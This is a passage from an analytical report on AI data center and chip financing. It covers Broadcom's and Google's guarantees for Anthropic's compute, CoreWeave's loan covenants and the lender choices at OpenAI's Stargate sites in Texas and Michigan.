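So the chip supplier gains control before any lender does. The lenders have a claim on the racks, but they would probably need to use it only if Broadcom also broke its promise. Atlas, which owns the SPV, would have even less influence.

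The $29 billion limit is slightly below the $30 billion of senior debt, probably because Anthropic will have repaid some of the money for the early racks before the last ones arrive. The senior debt may therefore never reach $30 billion. If it did, the senior lenders could lose up to $1 billion, but only if the racks were worthless when the debt peaked.

Cape Fear Advisors point out that accounting rules require a guarantor to report the most it could pay before recovering anything from the collateral, so the limit isn't a forecast of Broadcom's loss. Nobody knows how much Broadcom would recover. Huxiu compares the racks with aircraft, whose resale values are fairly predictable, and notes that AI chips have no mature secondhand market.

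The price would also depend on why Anthropic failed. If a competitor had taken its customers while compute was still scarce, Broadcom could find a new user for the racks quickly. If demand for AI had fallen across the industry, Broadcom would have to sell or rent them when few companies wanted more chips.

### The buildings, and Google's promise

Another set of loans pays for the buildings that will house the racks. Five project companies borrowed a total of $15.2 billion to build data centers that Fluidstack will rent for Anthropic's use. Epoch AI gives the size and debt of each, and the last column is calculated from those figures.

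| Site | Developer | Power for computing | Debt | Debt per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.7 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.3 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.3 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack joint venture | 430 MW | $5.7 billion | $13.3 million |

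Lenders provide far less debt per megawatt for even the most heavily indebted buildings than for the chips. AI XPV's debt is roughly $30 million per megawatt, about three times the average for the buildings. The River Bend and Meridian Arc loans may be larger per megawatt than those for other buildings because the developers put in less of their own money, or because those sites are more expensive to build.

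Using several developers spreads the construction risk and lets building go ahead at several sites at once. Each developer already had a site with power or permits, which would take even a well-funded lab years to assemble. But Fluidstack is the tenant at all five sites, and it depends on Anthropic for the money to pay the rent.

Google addresses that weakness by promising to cover part of the lenders' losses at each site if Fluidstack stops paying, though the terms differ between sites. At Lake Mariner, Google would take over the lease or make a termination payment. That lease has two five-year extension options.

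Google's promise at Lake Mariner takes effect only when the lease on the relevant building begins. Until then, the lenders rely on TeraWulf's commitment to finish construction. If a building is late, Google doesn't have to pay yet, Fluidstack doesn't owe rent and AI XPV may have racks with nowhere to install them. Construction delays could therefore also become a problem for the chip lenders.

Anthropic's chip lease runs for five years, but Fluidstack's building lease runs for ten. When the first racks come off lease, Anthropic can keep them, if the SPV agrees to a new lease, or replace them. If it does neither, Fluidstack still owes rent on the hall for another five years, and Google may have to take on that obligation after the chip lenders have already been repaid.

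If Anthropic failed, Broadcom would decide what happens to the racks, and Google could take over the halls that house them. Neither the racks nor the halls would be much use without the other unless someone moved the racks. The two companies already develop TPUs together, so they would probably reach an agreement, and Google could become the new customer for the racks too. Google, which owns about 14% of Anthropic but is also one of its main rivals, could then end up running a large part of Anthropic's compute without having bought the buildings or the chips beforehand.

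Google has since backed a much larger project, a 2,900-acre campus that the developer Nexus Data Centers is building at Hubbard, Texas, about 70 miles south of Dallas. The campus has its own gas power plant and Anthropic as the main tenant. According to JRJ's *Anthropic关联数据中心获13亿美元私募信贷贷款，AI基建融资再添巨型交易* (2026), the financing is about $16 billion, slightly more than the debt at the five Fluidstack sites combined. Banks are leading most of it. The investment firm Eagle Point is the largest investor in a $1.3 billion mezzanine loan, which ranks below the senior debt.

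Eagle Point began work on the project around September 2025, planning a much smaller loan of about $150 million secured on the land. The deal became far easier to arrange after Anthropic won the bidding to be the main tenant and Google agreed to guarantee the senior debt. Hubbard is the first site that Nexus has tried to develop, so lenders had little track record to rely on. Nexus may replace some of the bank loans with high-yield bonds, which would require a credit rating.

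TeraWulf has also signed a 20-year lease directly with Anthropic, worth about $19 billion, for a site at Hawesville, Kentucky. Cape Fear Advisors report that TeraWulf expects an "investment-grade credit" to support the payments but hasn't named the company.

### A larger vehicle, and a loan for the rent

On October 26, Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley (2026) announced $63 billion in financing for more Broadcom chips and networking equipment, surpassing the June deal as the largest chip financing for Anthropic. A new SPV will buy the equipment and lease it to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027.

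About $43.5 billion of the money is first-lien debt, which has the first claim on the equipment, according to KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*. Broadcom promised support for an amount equal to that debt. The remaining $19.5 billion or so ranks second and has no such promise. So far, Blackstone is the only lender to commit money to this second portion.

| | June deal | October deal |
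|---|---|---|
| Total debt | $34.5 billion | $63 billion |
| Debt with Broadcom's support | $30 billion | About $43.5 billion |
| Debt without it | $4.5 billion | About $19.5 billion |
| Share without it | 13% | 31% |

The larger unsupported share could mean that lenders had become more comfortable with Anthropic, that Broadcom had become more careful with its guarantees, or both. In August, Broadcom had discussed a similar split for a larger package, with $60 billion to $70 billion of senior debt and roughly $30 billion of junior debt, for chips that would serve Anthropic and other companies (Dina, 2026, *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips*).

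Broadcom's support for the two deals totals up to $72.5 billion. The most it could owe at any one time is lower, because Anthropic will have repaid part of the June debt before all the October equipment arrives. In May, Broadcom had about $65 billion of its own debt and $19.6 billion of cash.

Broadcom has also agreed to lend to Anthropic directly. Anthropic can issue up to $42 billion of notes to Broadcom, or to a financing partner that Broadcom chooses, to help pay for TPU capacity. According to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, the money could cover about a third of a $125.2 billion five-year lease commitment. That lease is part of the roughly $800 billion of compute commitments that Mowshowitz (2026) counts for the company in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

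Anthropic doesn't have to pay the interest on these notes in cash. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the interest compounds at 9% a year. If Anthropic borrowed the whole $42 billion at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe almost $65 billion. The notes can also convert into Anthropic shares, which would make its chip supplier a part-owner.

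Unlike the backstops, which cost Broadcom nothing unless Anthropic defaults, the notes would use Broadcom's own money unless a partner bought them. Some of that money would probably come back through the leases as payment for Broadcom's chips. If Anthropic then failed, Broadcom could lose the loan and have to pay on its guarantees just as it lost a huge customer. *Broadcom leiht Anthropic Milliarden für Chips* (trend, 2026) puts Anthropic's share of Broadcom's AI revenue at around a third in 2027. Broadcom expects about $115 billion in AI revenue in its 2027 financial year, so Anthropic's share would be around $38 billion.

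In its prospectus, Anthropic warned of "potential conflicts of interest" because Broadcom both supplies its hardware and finances it, and Broadcom's pricing decisions could affect how much compute Anthropic can get. Anthropic also put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit in April and may have to add more.

Certain defaults could make a large part of Anthropic's lease payments due immediately and limit its ability to use the $42 billion loan to pay them. So the loan could help Anthropic through a period when rent grows faster than revenue, but it might not be available in an emergency.

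### Nvidia's version

Nvidia's plan to raise more than $500 billion through six financial firms is much larger than anything Broadcom has completed, but less definite. The firms are Apollo, Blackstone, KKR, BlackRock, Brookfield and Goldman Sachs. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's optional backstop would be up to $125 billion, according to Reuters.

Nvidia's option gives it more freedom than Broadcom has in its two deals. Nvidia could guarantee the debt of a new cloud company with no credit history and let a stronger customer borrow without a guarantee. Even if Nvidia used the whole $125 billion, it would back only a quarter of the lenders' money, while Broadcom supports 87% of the debt in the June deal and 69% in the October one.

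Huang argues for lending against Nvidia's chips because many companies can use them. He called them "revenue-generating assets" that owners can transfer between users. That should help their resale value, so lenders might accept a smaller guarantee. But Huang has an interest in selling the chips, and finding a buyer for a few thousand of them doesn't prove that the market could absorb a gigawatt's worth after a large customer failed.

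Nvidia may be willing to take on more risk for one customer. trend cites media reports that Nvidia was negotiating a $250 billion guarantee for OpenAI, in which it already owns a stake. That is twice the maximum Nvidia could backstop under the plan with the six firms, and all of it would depend on a single company.

### How far the suppliers' credit can stretch

Epoch AI argues that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. It notes that lenders committed nearly $50 billion to Anthropic's chips and buildings, for a program the company announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Much of the financing came together in early 2026, before that revenue rose to more than $47 billion in May. Epoch AI reasons that if lenders would support Anthropic when it was smaller, they should support much larger projects as the labs grow. Successful early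 deals would also give later lenders a payment record to study.

Only the $4.5 billion of junior chip debt, about 9% of the total, relied on Anthropic alone, without a promise from Broadcom or Google. Epoch AI recognizes this weakness and makes its conclusion depend on established companies taking part of the risk. Its case study shows that lenders will finance a lab with a strong guarantor, but provides much less evidence about what they would do without one.

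The October deal strengthens Epoch AI's case because it attracted more than four times as much debt without a supplier's guarantee. The deal was also larger than the entire $50 billion in the case study, but it made the guarantor's problem bigger.

Moody's regards Broadcom as one of the strongest large technology companies, but warned that the risk would increase if Broadcom entered several such deals in a short period to meet the labs' needs. Broadcom has now completed two in less than five months, and its platform's 20 GW target implies many more. Tom Curcuruto, a Bank of America analyst, estimated in August that Broadcom's chip-financing vehicle could have $370 billion of senior debt by mid-2029. He lowered his recommendation on Broadcom's bonds.

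Huxiu also attributes to the same analysis a maximum loss of $42 billion if every customer defaulted and every chip became worthless. That can't be right if Broadcom guarantees $370 billion of debt secured by those chips. The $42 billion figure probably assumes that Broadcom would recover most of the money by selling or renting out the racks, so it is only as reliable as the estimate of what used chips would fetch.

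S&P called the June guarantee mildly negative for Broadcom's credit and was leaning towards counting it as debt, according to Huxiu. If S&P counted every new guarantee as debt, each one would use up some of the borrowing capacity that makes Broadcom's promise valuable. A lower rating would raise the cost of later deals and could lead some lenders to ask for more protection.

Bond investors have started to charge a little for the risk. By late August, the yield on a Broadcom bond due in 2031 had risen about 0.14 percentage points that month, according to 中财网's *博通AI融资担保致隐形杠杆激增 信用风险飙升* (2026). The price of insurance against a Broadcom default rose 0.28 points, more than for Oracle or SpaceX. These increases are small for a company this profitable, and they didn't prevent the much larger October deal.

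Google's guarantees are part of a wider increase among the large cloud companies. 杨 reports in *警示AI信用风险，穆迪：美国五大巨头表外义务3年翻至8倍，飙升至2.8万亿美元* that Moody's found guarantees at Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle rose from $51 billion to $137 billion in a year. That total excludes Broadcom and Nvidia.

Some critics object to the arrangement because suppliers are helping to finance their own sales. Jonathan Guilford and Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews compared Huang to a car salesman who finds wealthy backers for eager customers who can't afford the cars. The comparison is fair to the customers' balance sheets, but it doesn't show that demand for the chips is fake. Anthropic intends to use the compute it leases, and by May its own customers were paying it at a rate of $47 billion a year.

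A guarantee can also be a reasonable sales expense. Broadcom's chip division reported operating profit, before costs such as stock compensation, of $9.3 billion on $15 billion of revenue in the quarter to May 3. Complete racks probably earn a lower margin because they include other companies' parts, but Broadcom could still pay out a lot on a guarantee before the sale became unprofitable.

The danger is that Broadcom needs the sales to continue. In March its chief executive, Hock Tan, was still wary of using the company's balance sheet for such guarantees, 张 reports. He changed his mind as Nvidia used similar methods to sell more chips. By May, Broadcom had also promised to spend $128 billion on purchases, mainly inventory, almost all of it in its 2027 and 2028 financial years. If its customers couldn't raise money for their chips, Broadcom could be left with parts it had no use for, so refusing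 to guarantee a deal might also cost it a lot.

Campbell and Pau, in The Information, consider Broadcom's strategy a bigger gamble than Nvidia's because Broadcom has less money behind it. That seems right, especially since both of Broadcom's existing chip vehicles depend on one tenant. Epoch AI's conclusion has held up so far, and lenders have gone further than its case study showed. But continuing to build at this scale would require either many more guarantees from a few suppliers or a much larger group of lenders willing to take the labs' credit risk themselves.

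## What CoreWeave's lenders can require and seize

The neocloud CoreWeave rents Nvidia chips to companies such as Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft. Its credit rating is below investment grade, so its lenders rely mainly on the chips and on the customers' promises to pay, rather than on a supplier's guarantee like Broadcom's. They also write detailed terms into their loan agreements. As a listed company, CoreWeave has to publish the main agreements, with some names and terms redacted.

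### How one loan works

For most of its large contracts, CoreWeave sets up a subsidiary that borrows through a delayed draw term loan (DDTL), which lenders pay out in stages as the subsidiary acquires chips. It has seven of these loans, numbered from 1.0 to 5.5. CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026) for DDTL 5.0, a $3.1 billion loan signed in May, works roughly like this:

1. CoreWeave transfers two customer contracts to the subsidiary.
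2. The subsidiary acquires the chips for those contracts and uses the loan to pay part of the cost.
3. The customers pay the subsidiary, whose bank accounts the lenders can take over if something goes wrong.
4. The subsidiary pays interest and principal to the lenders.
5. CoreWeave can take out what is left, provided there is no default, the loan payments are up to date and a cash reserve is full.

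CoreWeave owns all of the subsidiary, which normally holds title to the chips. The only exception is when CoreWeave has a tax exemption deal for a site. The other party to that deal may then hold title, but the subsidiary or the lenders must have the first claim on the chips.

According to *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), CoreWeave guarantees every loan except DDTL 4.0, but its guarantee of DDTL 3.0 covers only one of the two borrowers. These guarantees probably protect lenders less than they seem to, because lenders are most likely to need them when CoreWeave itself is in trouble.

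### The clauses that matter for control

CoreWeave's *Fifth Amendment to Credit Agreement* (2025) lists the covenants in DDTL 2.0, a loan led by Blackstone. The table combines them with terms from the newer loans.

| Subject | What the lenders have | Loan |
|---|---|---|
| Collateral | First claim on the chips, customer contracts, data center leases, bank accounts and the subsidiary's own shares | 5.0 |
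| Advance rate | Up to 90% of equipment cost for customers with strong credit, 60% for others | 2.0 |
| Conditions for paying out the loan | Chips delivered to a named site or close to it, insurance in place, power switched on and secured for the whole customer contract | 5.0 |
| Cash trap | Cash stays in the subsidiary after a breach serious enough to end a customer contract | 3.0, 4.0, 5.0, 5.5 |
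| Coverage | Income after running costs of at least 1.35 times the loan payments | 5.0, 5.5 |
| Customer contracts | Lead banks' consent to material changes | 3.0 |
| New debt | Limits on borrowing, on pledging assets to others and on selling them | 2.0 |
| Monitoring and law | Inspections, chip serial numbers, and compliance with sanctions, money-laundering and data protection laws | 2.0 |

The advance rate, the share of equipment cost that lenders finance, depends on the customer because the customer's payments repay the loan. Under DDTL 2.1, lenders finance 90% of the cost against one group of contracts, reportedly Microsoft's, and 75% against another, reportedly OpenAI's. So it is cheaper for CoreWeave to build for a customer with excellent credit, even if that customer promises the lenders nothing directly.

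Fortune (2025) reported that one of CoreWeave's existing loans barred the company from borrowing more until it had repaid that loan. CoreWeave got around this by creating another vehicle to borrow for an $11.9 billion OpenAI contract. The covenant protected the lenders' collateral but did little to stop the group as a whole from taking on debt.

Lenders also worry that a customer will renegotiate. DDTL 2.1 has an unusually strict clause, added in September 2025, that prevents changes to certain customer contracts from reducing the loan's scheduled repayments unless the lenders agree. If a customer negotiates a lower price, CoreWeave has to cover the difference from other sources.

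The cash trap gives lenders some power before a default. If CoreWeave delivers a cluster so badly that the customer gains the right to cancel, the customer might stay and negotiate, but meanwhile the subsidiary cannot send its spare cash to CoreWeave. DDTL 4.0 has a second trap that applies if CoreWeave itself goes bankrupt.

Bankruptcy is a default under DDTL 5.0. CoreWeave (2026) also ties default under DDTL 4.0 to the subsidiary's material contracts. If the DDTL 5.0 lenders demanded early repayment during the first three years, the subsidiary would also owe a penalty, which falls to 2% in the second year and 1% in the third. CoreWeave can cure some breaches by putting new cash into the subsidiary.

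If lenders had to seize something, the subsidiary's shares might be more useful than the chips, because the shares would give them a working business, including the customer contracts and the right to stay in the data centers. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) point out in *CoreWeave* that customers owe payment only for capacity that CoreWeave makes available. An AI lab that lost access to its chips during a dispute would have little reason to keep paying, so the lenders would probably want CoreWeave or another operator to keep the chips running.

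A rival could in theory buy the loan and then foreclose on the chips. The DDTL 5.0 agreement makes this harder by letting CoreWeave bar named competitors from becoming lenders.

### No sign of a clause about AI models

The agreements don't appear to give lenders any say over how customers build, test or release AI models. None of the headings for covenants, defaults or remedies in DDTL 2.0 mentions models, and neither do the collateral, payout and cash-trap terms of DDTL 5.0. A redacted passage could contain such a clause, but that would be surprising. The closest terms are promises to obey the law, presumably including export controls on chips, and they bind CoreWeave's companies rather than the lab that rents from them.

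Lenders could still affect a lab's decision indirectly. If OpenAI wanted to slow a training run, it could leave its rented chips idle and keep paying, and the lenders would have no reason to object. If it instead asked CoreWeave to shrink the contract, the lead banks on DDTL 3.0 could refuse their consent to protect the loan payments, largely regardless of why OpenAI wanted less compute.

### What lenders asked for when CoreWeave needed a waiver

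On December 31, 2024, the DDTL 2.0 lenders granted CoreWeave a "limited waiver". CoreWeave's *Third Amendment to Credit Agreement* (2026), which followed in February 2025, doesn't detail the breach, but its terms suggest that the breach involved chips held by foreign companies that had not properly joined the loan. The lenders agreed to treat CoreWeave's British, Swedish and Spanish companies as if they had joined, but only until deadlines between March 31 and June 13, 2025.

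In return, CoreWeave had to complete a list of tasks on time, and missing a deadline would count as a default unless the lead lenders extended that deadline. It also had to certify the collateral to the lead lenders' satisfaction, pay the lenders' legal fees and give up any claims it might have had against them over the loan.

CoreWeave went public the month after this amendment. According to Quartr's *CoreWeave (CRWV) Registration Filing summary*, the company planned to hold $500 million of the proceeds as restricted cash for DDTL 2.0. This plan may have been unrelated to the waiver.

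A year later, CoreWeave needed the terms of its DDTL 3.0 loan, which pays for chips it rents to OpenAI, to match a later delivery schedule. CoreWeave's *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2026), which all the lenders signed on December 31, 2025, sets out what each side agreed to in exchange.

CoreWeave's lenders postponed or loosened several tests. The coverage test, which requires income of 1.4 times the loan payments, now starts in October 2027. Another test, which requires CoreWeave's billings to OpenAI to reach at least 85% of its projections, moved to February 2026 and uses newer projections. The lenders also let CoreWeave fix failures with new cash as often as it likes until October 28, 2026, and in at most three of any four months after that. Reuters' *CoreWeave Amends Credit Agreement to Ease Liquidity and Covenant Terms* (2026) reports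 that the lenders also reduced the cash reserve to $100 million for part of 2026.

The lenders mostly asked for information and a veto:

- Until May 2026, CoreWeave had to send monthly updates within five business days, signed by an officer, and try to get its on-site construction consultant to confirm them.
- Before each new payout, it had to sign a certificate about the amended OpenAI order. The exact wording is redacted.
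- The lead banks, Morgan Stanley and MUFG, gained a right to approve material changes to the customer contract, including changes that wouldn't hurt the lenders. A bank loses this right if it sells half or more of its original share of the loan.

The amendment's published text does not include a higher interest rate. iTiger describes the amendment as a way to "buy time", which seems fair. Calling a default would have left the lenders with a half-finished cluster, whereas waiting gave them a good chance of getting a paying customer. This gave CoreWeave some bargaining power, which it presumably understood.

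### The 2026 loans

CoreWeave's borrowing costs in 2026 depended heavily on which customer backed the loan. The table gives each loan's interest margin over SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight lending.

| Loan | Month | Size | Customers | Margin over SOFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDTL 4.0 | March | $8.5 billion | Meta | 2.25 points |
| DDTL 5.0 | May | $3.1 billion | Two, unnamed | 4.5 points |
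| DDTL 5.5 | August | $2.6 billion | Reportedly Anthropic and two trading firms | 5.5 points |
| New Meta-backed loan | December | $4.3 billion | Meta | 3.25 points |

CoreWeave announced that DDTL 4.0 was the first loan of this kind to get an investment-grade rating, with an A3 from Moody's and an A (low) from DBRS. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) values the Meta contracts behind it at $19 billion or more. Lenders had become much more comfortable with chips as collateral in two years. When CoreWeave arranged DDTL 2.0 in 2024, even the layers for customers with strong credit cost 6 to 6.5 percentage points over SOFR, and the riskiest layer cost 13 points over, according to IFR's *North America Private Debt Loan*.

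DDTL 5.0 had a lower rating, Ba2 from Moody's and BB+ from Fitch, but investors wanted more of it than was available. CoreWeave (2026) calls it the first chip-backed loan of its kind to go through the public loan market, where many funds can buy small pieces. Access to that market should give CoreWeave more lenders to choose from, but having many lenders could make a future waiver harder to negotiate than it would be with a handful of Blackstone funds.

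In November, CoreWeave began arranging another loan to buy Nvidia chips for Meta. It originally planned to borrow about $4.5 billion at a yield of 7% to 7.5%. By December 1, the loan had shrunk to $4.3 billion and the yield had risen to at least 7.6%, according to 金融界's *CoreWeave以Meta GPU租约抵押寻求43亿美元贷款 收益率7.6%* (2026). Investors' orders for the loan still exceeded $8 billion, EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026) reported.

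CoreWeave's unsecured bonds due in 2032 yielded about 16% at the time. On $4.3 billion, the difference between that and the loan's 7.6% is around $360 million a year, which gives some idea of how much lenders value the chips and the Meta contract. The loan is still riskier than lending to Meta, whose own five-year notes pay 5.85%. In the Meta agreement CoreWeave has already published, Meta pays only for services it receives, so lenders relying on similar terms would lose out if CoreWeave couldn't deliver. Cape Fear Advisors note that Meta could remove that risk by guaranteeing the loan or promising to pay unconditionally, but the final terms weren't yet public in late November.

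These loans are only part of what CoreWeave owes. Its debt rose by $25.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, with about $8 billion of that in the loan subsidiaries and the rest at the parent company or in supplier financing. CoreWeave says it doesn't plan to issue more unsecured debt at current yields through 2027, when the group must repay $11 billion of principal. Holders of its unsecured bonds can claim only what remains after the subsidiaries' lenders are repaid, so each well-protected loan makes the bonds somewhat riskier.

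### Three-year contracts and a five-year loan

The contracts behind DDTL 5.5 last about three years on average, but the loan runs for about five. CoreWeave (2026) sees this as evidence that lenders are confident in long-term demand for its chips. The customers are reportedly Anthropic and the trading firms Jane Street and Hudson River Trading (The Energy Mag, *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread*, 2026). When their contracts end, CoreWeave has to renew them or find someone else to rent the chips.

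How much would the chips need to earn in years four and five? CoreWeave hasn't published the repayment schedule, so the following estimate makes some assumptions:

- CoreWeave borrows the full $2.6 billion. The loan can cover at most 70% of the capital cost, so the equipment costs about $3.7 billion.
- SOFR stays near 4%, which makes the interest rate 9.5%.
- The subsidiary repays the loan in five equal yearly instalments.
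- The equipment costs $35 million per megawatt, a little more than Anthropic's TPUs. That gives 106 megawatts.
- Renting the building, electricity and other running costs come to $4 million per megawatt a year.

The instalments are then $677 million a year, and $1.18 billion is still outstanding after three years. Across 106 megawatts, the instalments come to $6.4 million per megawatt a year, and running costs bring the rent needed to $10.4 million per megawatt a year.

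| Case | Rent needed per megawatt in years four and five |
|---|---|
| Just enough to repay the loan | $10.4 million |
| Enough to pass the 1.35 coverage test | $12.6 million |
| Slower repayments, with $1.8 billion left after three years | $13.8 million |
| Half the chips idle | About $21 million for each megawatt in use |

CoreWeave said in November that it was charging $20 million to $25 million per megawatt a year on four- and five-year contracts, and more than $40 million on short ones. Rents for these chips would have to fall by almost half from $20 million by 2030, or by about three-quarters from the short-contract price, before the loan ran short. Finding enough customers looks like the bigger problem. If half the chips were idle, the rest would have to earn roughly what new chips earn today on long contracts to cover the loan.

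The subsidiary may well produce enough cash in the first three years to repay the whole loan. At $25 million per megawatt, it would have about $1.5 billion a year left after running costs and loan payments. But if DDTL 5.5 treats spare cash the way DDTL 5.0 does, CoreWeave can take that money out each month as long as nothing has gone wrong. CoreWeave will probably have spent it on other data centers by year four. The lenders would then depend on new rent and on CoreWeave's guarantee.

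To compensate for this risk, the lenders charged one percentage point more than on DDTL 5.0, or $26 million a year on the full loan, and lent a smaller share of the equipment cost than on the Meta loans. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*, observes that the ratings didn't reflect the wider spread.

### How long the chips stay valuable

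The loan's safety therefore depends on what three-year-old chips will be worth, which is disputed. CoreWeave spreads the cost of its servers over six years in its accounts. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry argued that cloud companies were assuming their equipment would last far too long. Nvidia releases a much better chip every year or two, so in his view the companies were understating their costs and overstating their profits.

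Depreciation on the equipment in this example is $620 million a year with a six-year life and $930 million with a four-year life. The longer life raises annual profit by $310 million without changing how much cash comes in. It also makes the loan look safer. After three years, the chips' book value would be $1.86 billion with a six-year life, well above the $1.18 billion of debt, but only $0.93 billion with a four-year life, which is less than the debt.

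The main argument that AI chips have a long useful life is that customers still pay for old ones. Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, said in late 2025 that when a contract ended for a batch of H100s, which Nvidia launched in 2022, a new customer immediately rented them at 95% of the old price. Labs can also move older chips from training models to running finished ones, which is often less demanding.

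Chips could have a short useful life even if they don't break, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. If a data center is already using all its available power, its owner may earn more by replacing working chips with newer ones. For now, the power shortage keeps old chips in demand because customers can't get enough computing capacity, but it also makes the power those chips use more valuable. CoreWeave might eventually want to replace the old chips while its lenders still want them rented out.

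Some lenders account for chip depreciation in their loan terms rather than relying on CoreWeave's accounts. DDTL 2.0 and 2.1 can require faster repayment to keep the debt below a set share of the chips' depreciated cost, and DDTL 5.0 has its own GPU depreciation schedule.

CoreWeave's current prices support the optimists, but they come from a period of shortage. The gap between its short and long contract prices may be a better guide to future prices. A customer who pays $25 million a year for five years pays $125 million. If the first two years are worth $40 million each, the last three are worth $15 million a year. If the customer pays $20 million a year instead, the last three are worth about $7 million a year. The $10.4 million needed to repay DDTL 5.5 falls between those two figures.

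This probably makes the outlook seem worse than it is, since customers get a discount for committing to five years and CoreWeave can borrow more cheaply against their contracts. A six-year life seems plausible while compute is scarce. It is much less plausible when new chips are plentiful, which is also when CoreWeave would have the most trouble finding new customers for the DDTL 5.5 chips.

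## OpenAI's Stargate sites and the lenders who chose which to fund

CoreWeave's lenders set new conditions when the company needed changes to loans they had already made. An investor that hasn't committed money can turn a project down, as Blue Owl, the private credit firm behind Hyperion, reportedly did with one of OpenAI's Stargate sites in December 2025.

Stargate is OpenAI's program to build very large data centers, with an investment target of $500 billion. OpenAI announced it in January 2025 with Oracle, the Japanese investment company SoftBank and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investor. It also includes projects abroad, such as a campus in Abu Dhabi. Two American sites, in Texas and Michigan, offer a test of the narrow claim that financiers influence which sites companies build, when, where and at what price.

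### Who owns what at Abilene

The first Stargate site is in Abilene, Texas, on a campus developed by the energy company Lancium. In October 2024, the data center developer Crusoe formed a $3.4 billion joint venture with Blue Owl funds and the investment firm Primary Digital Infrastructure to pay for two buildings there. JPMorgan then arranged a $2.3 billion construction loan, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing* (2025). In May 2025, Crusoe announced six more buildings, which brought the venture to $15 billion (Crusoe, 2025).

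The $3.4 billion probably includes the loan. The first two buildings supply 206 megawatts (MW) for computing, so even without adding the loan, $3.4 billion comes to $16.5 million per megawatt, a lot for buildings without chips. If the loan is included, the partners put in about $1.1 billion of equity, roughly a third of the cost.

Oracle rents all eight buildings, fills them with its own Nvidia chips and sells the computing capacity to OpenAI. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the finished site will hold the equivalent of about one million H100s. The table shows the answers to the four ownership questions for each company in the chain, assuming the construction loan has ordinary terms.

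| Company | Holds title to | Decides how the compute is used | Control after a default | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lancium | The wider campus, possibly including the land under the buildings | No | Little | Future income from the site |
| Crusoe, Blue Owl funds and Primary Digital | The buildings | No, while Oracle pays | Can look for a new tenant if Oracle fails | Their equity, before the lenders lose anything |
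| JPMorgan and any other lenders | Nothing, but they have a claim on the buildings | No | Can seize the buildings if the venture fails | Any debt that the buildings and rent don't cover |
| Oracle | The chips | Chooses the customer | Can find another customer if OpenAI fails | Rent and chip costs that OpenAI no longer covers |
| OpenAI | Nothing | Chooses what to train and run | None | Its access to the compute |

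OpenAI has the most say over the compute but owns none of it. Oracle is the intermediary between OpenAI and everyone who financed the buildings, so OpenAI could stop paying Oracle without causing a default on the construction loan, as long as Oracle kept paying its rent.

### Blue Owl's refusal in Michigan

Related Digital, part of the property group Related Companies, is the developer of the Michigan site in Saline Township, near Ann Arbor. Oracle is again the tenant. On December 17, 2025, the Financial Times reported that Blue Owl, which had been Oracle's main partner on its largest American data centers, would not back the project. Blue Owl had been discussing a package of up to $10 billion for it.

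The companies and the newspaper's sources disagreed about what had happened. The sources, cited in Newser's *Key Backer Walks Away From $10B Oracle AI Project* (2025), said lenders had pushed for tougher lease and debt terms, which made the deal less attractive to Blue Owl than its earlier ones. Blue Owl also worried about construction delays. A source in Business Recorder's *Oracle data center plan hit as Blue Owl walks* (2025) said the firm considered the Michigan leases less favorable than those in its other Oracle deals.

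Oracle said that Related Digital had chosen the best equity partner from a competitive group, and that the partner wasn't Blue Owl. Related Digital called reports that Blue Owl had walked away "unequivocally false" (Carmody, 2025, *Developers dispute that financing for Michigan data center project is "in limbo"*).

These accounts could both be true if Blue Owl disliked the leases and made a poor offer, which Related Digital then rejected. But Oracle seems to have overstated the competition. Blackstone was in talks but hadn't committed, and six weeks later Bloomberg's *Blackstone Weighs Bigger Role for Oracle’s Michigan Data Center* (2026) reported that other investors had balked at the risks.

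Blackstone eventually invested about $2 billion, half of what it had first considered, according to Bisnow's *Related, Oracle Finalizing $16B Data Center Financing Deal*. Bank of America had planned to arrange a construction loan for the rest. In April 2026 it sold $14 billion of bonds instead, and PIMCO bought about $10 billion of them. Paul Hastings (2026), the law firm that advised the banks on the sale, names the issuer as RD Michigan Property Owner I, a special-purpose company that Related Digital and Blackstone own jointly. The company develops and owns the campus.

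Blue Owl's absence didn't stop the project. Nearly every large investor would have had to decline for that to happen, and PIMCO alone was big enough to keep it going.

### What the replacement money cost

Lenders did change the terms. Bisnow reports that they demanded a lease under which Oracle would pay even if it didn't use all the capacity. The rating agency KBRA (2026), which gave the bonds a BBB rating, describes several other protections:

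- Oracle's parent company guarantees the four leases, which its cloud subsidiary signed.
- Rent starts on a fixed date, and Oracle can't cancel a lease because a building is late.
- Oracle pays to run and maintain the buildings, including their structure.
- Related Companies gives a limited guarantee during construction.
- The bonds' repayment doesn't rely on Oracle renewing the leases.

The last term is a major difference from Hyperion, because Meta can leave Hyperion after four years and Oracle has no such option. In exchange, the owners can have much less income to spare after debt payments. KBRA expects their income to average 1.14 times those payments, while CoreWeave's newer loans require 1.35 times.

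The bonds pay 7.5% and mature in 2045, according to The Star's *Oracle's US$16bil data centre financing wraps* (2026). BondbloX's *PIMCO, BofA Near $14bn Deal to Fund Oracle's Data Hub* reports that Oracle's own 2045 bonds were yielding 6.98% in April. On $14 billion, the difference comes to about $73 million a year.

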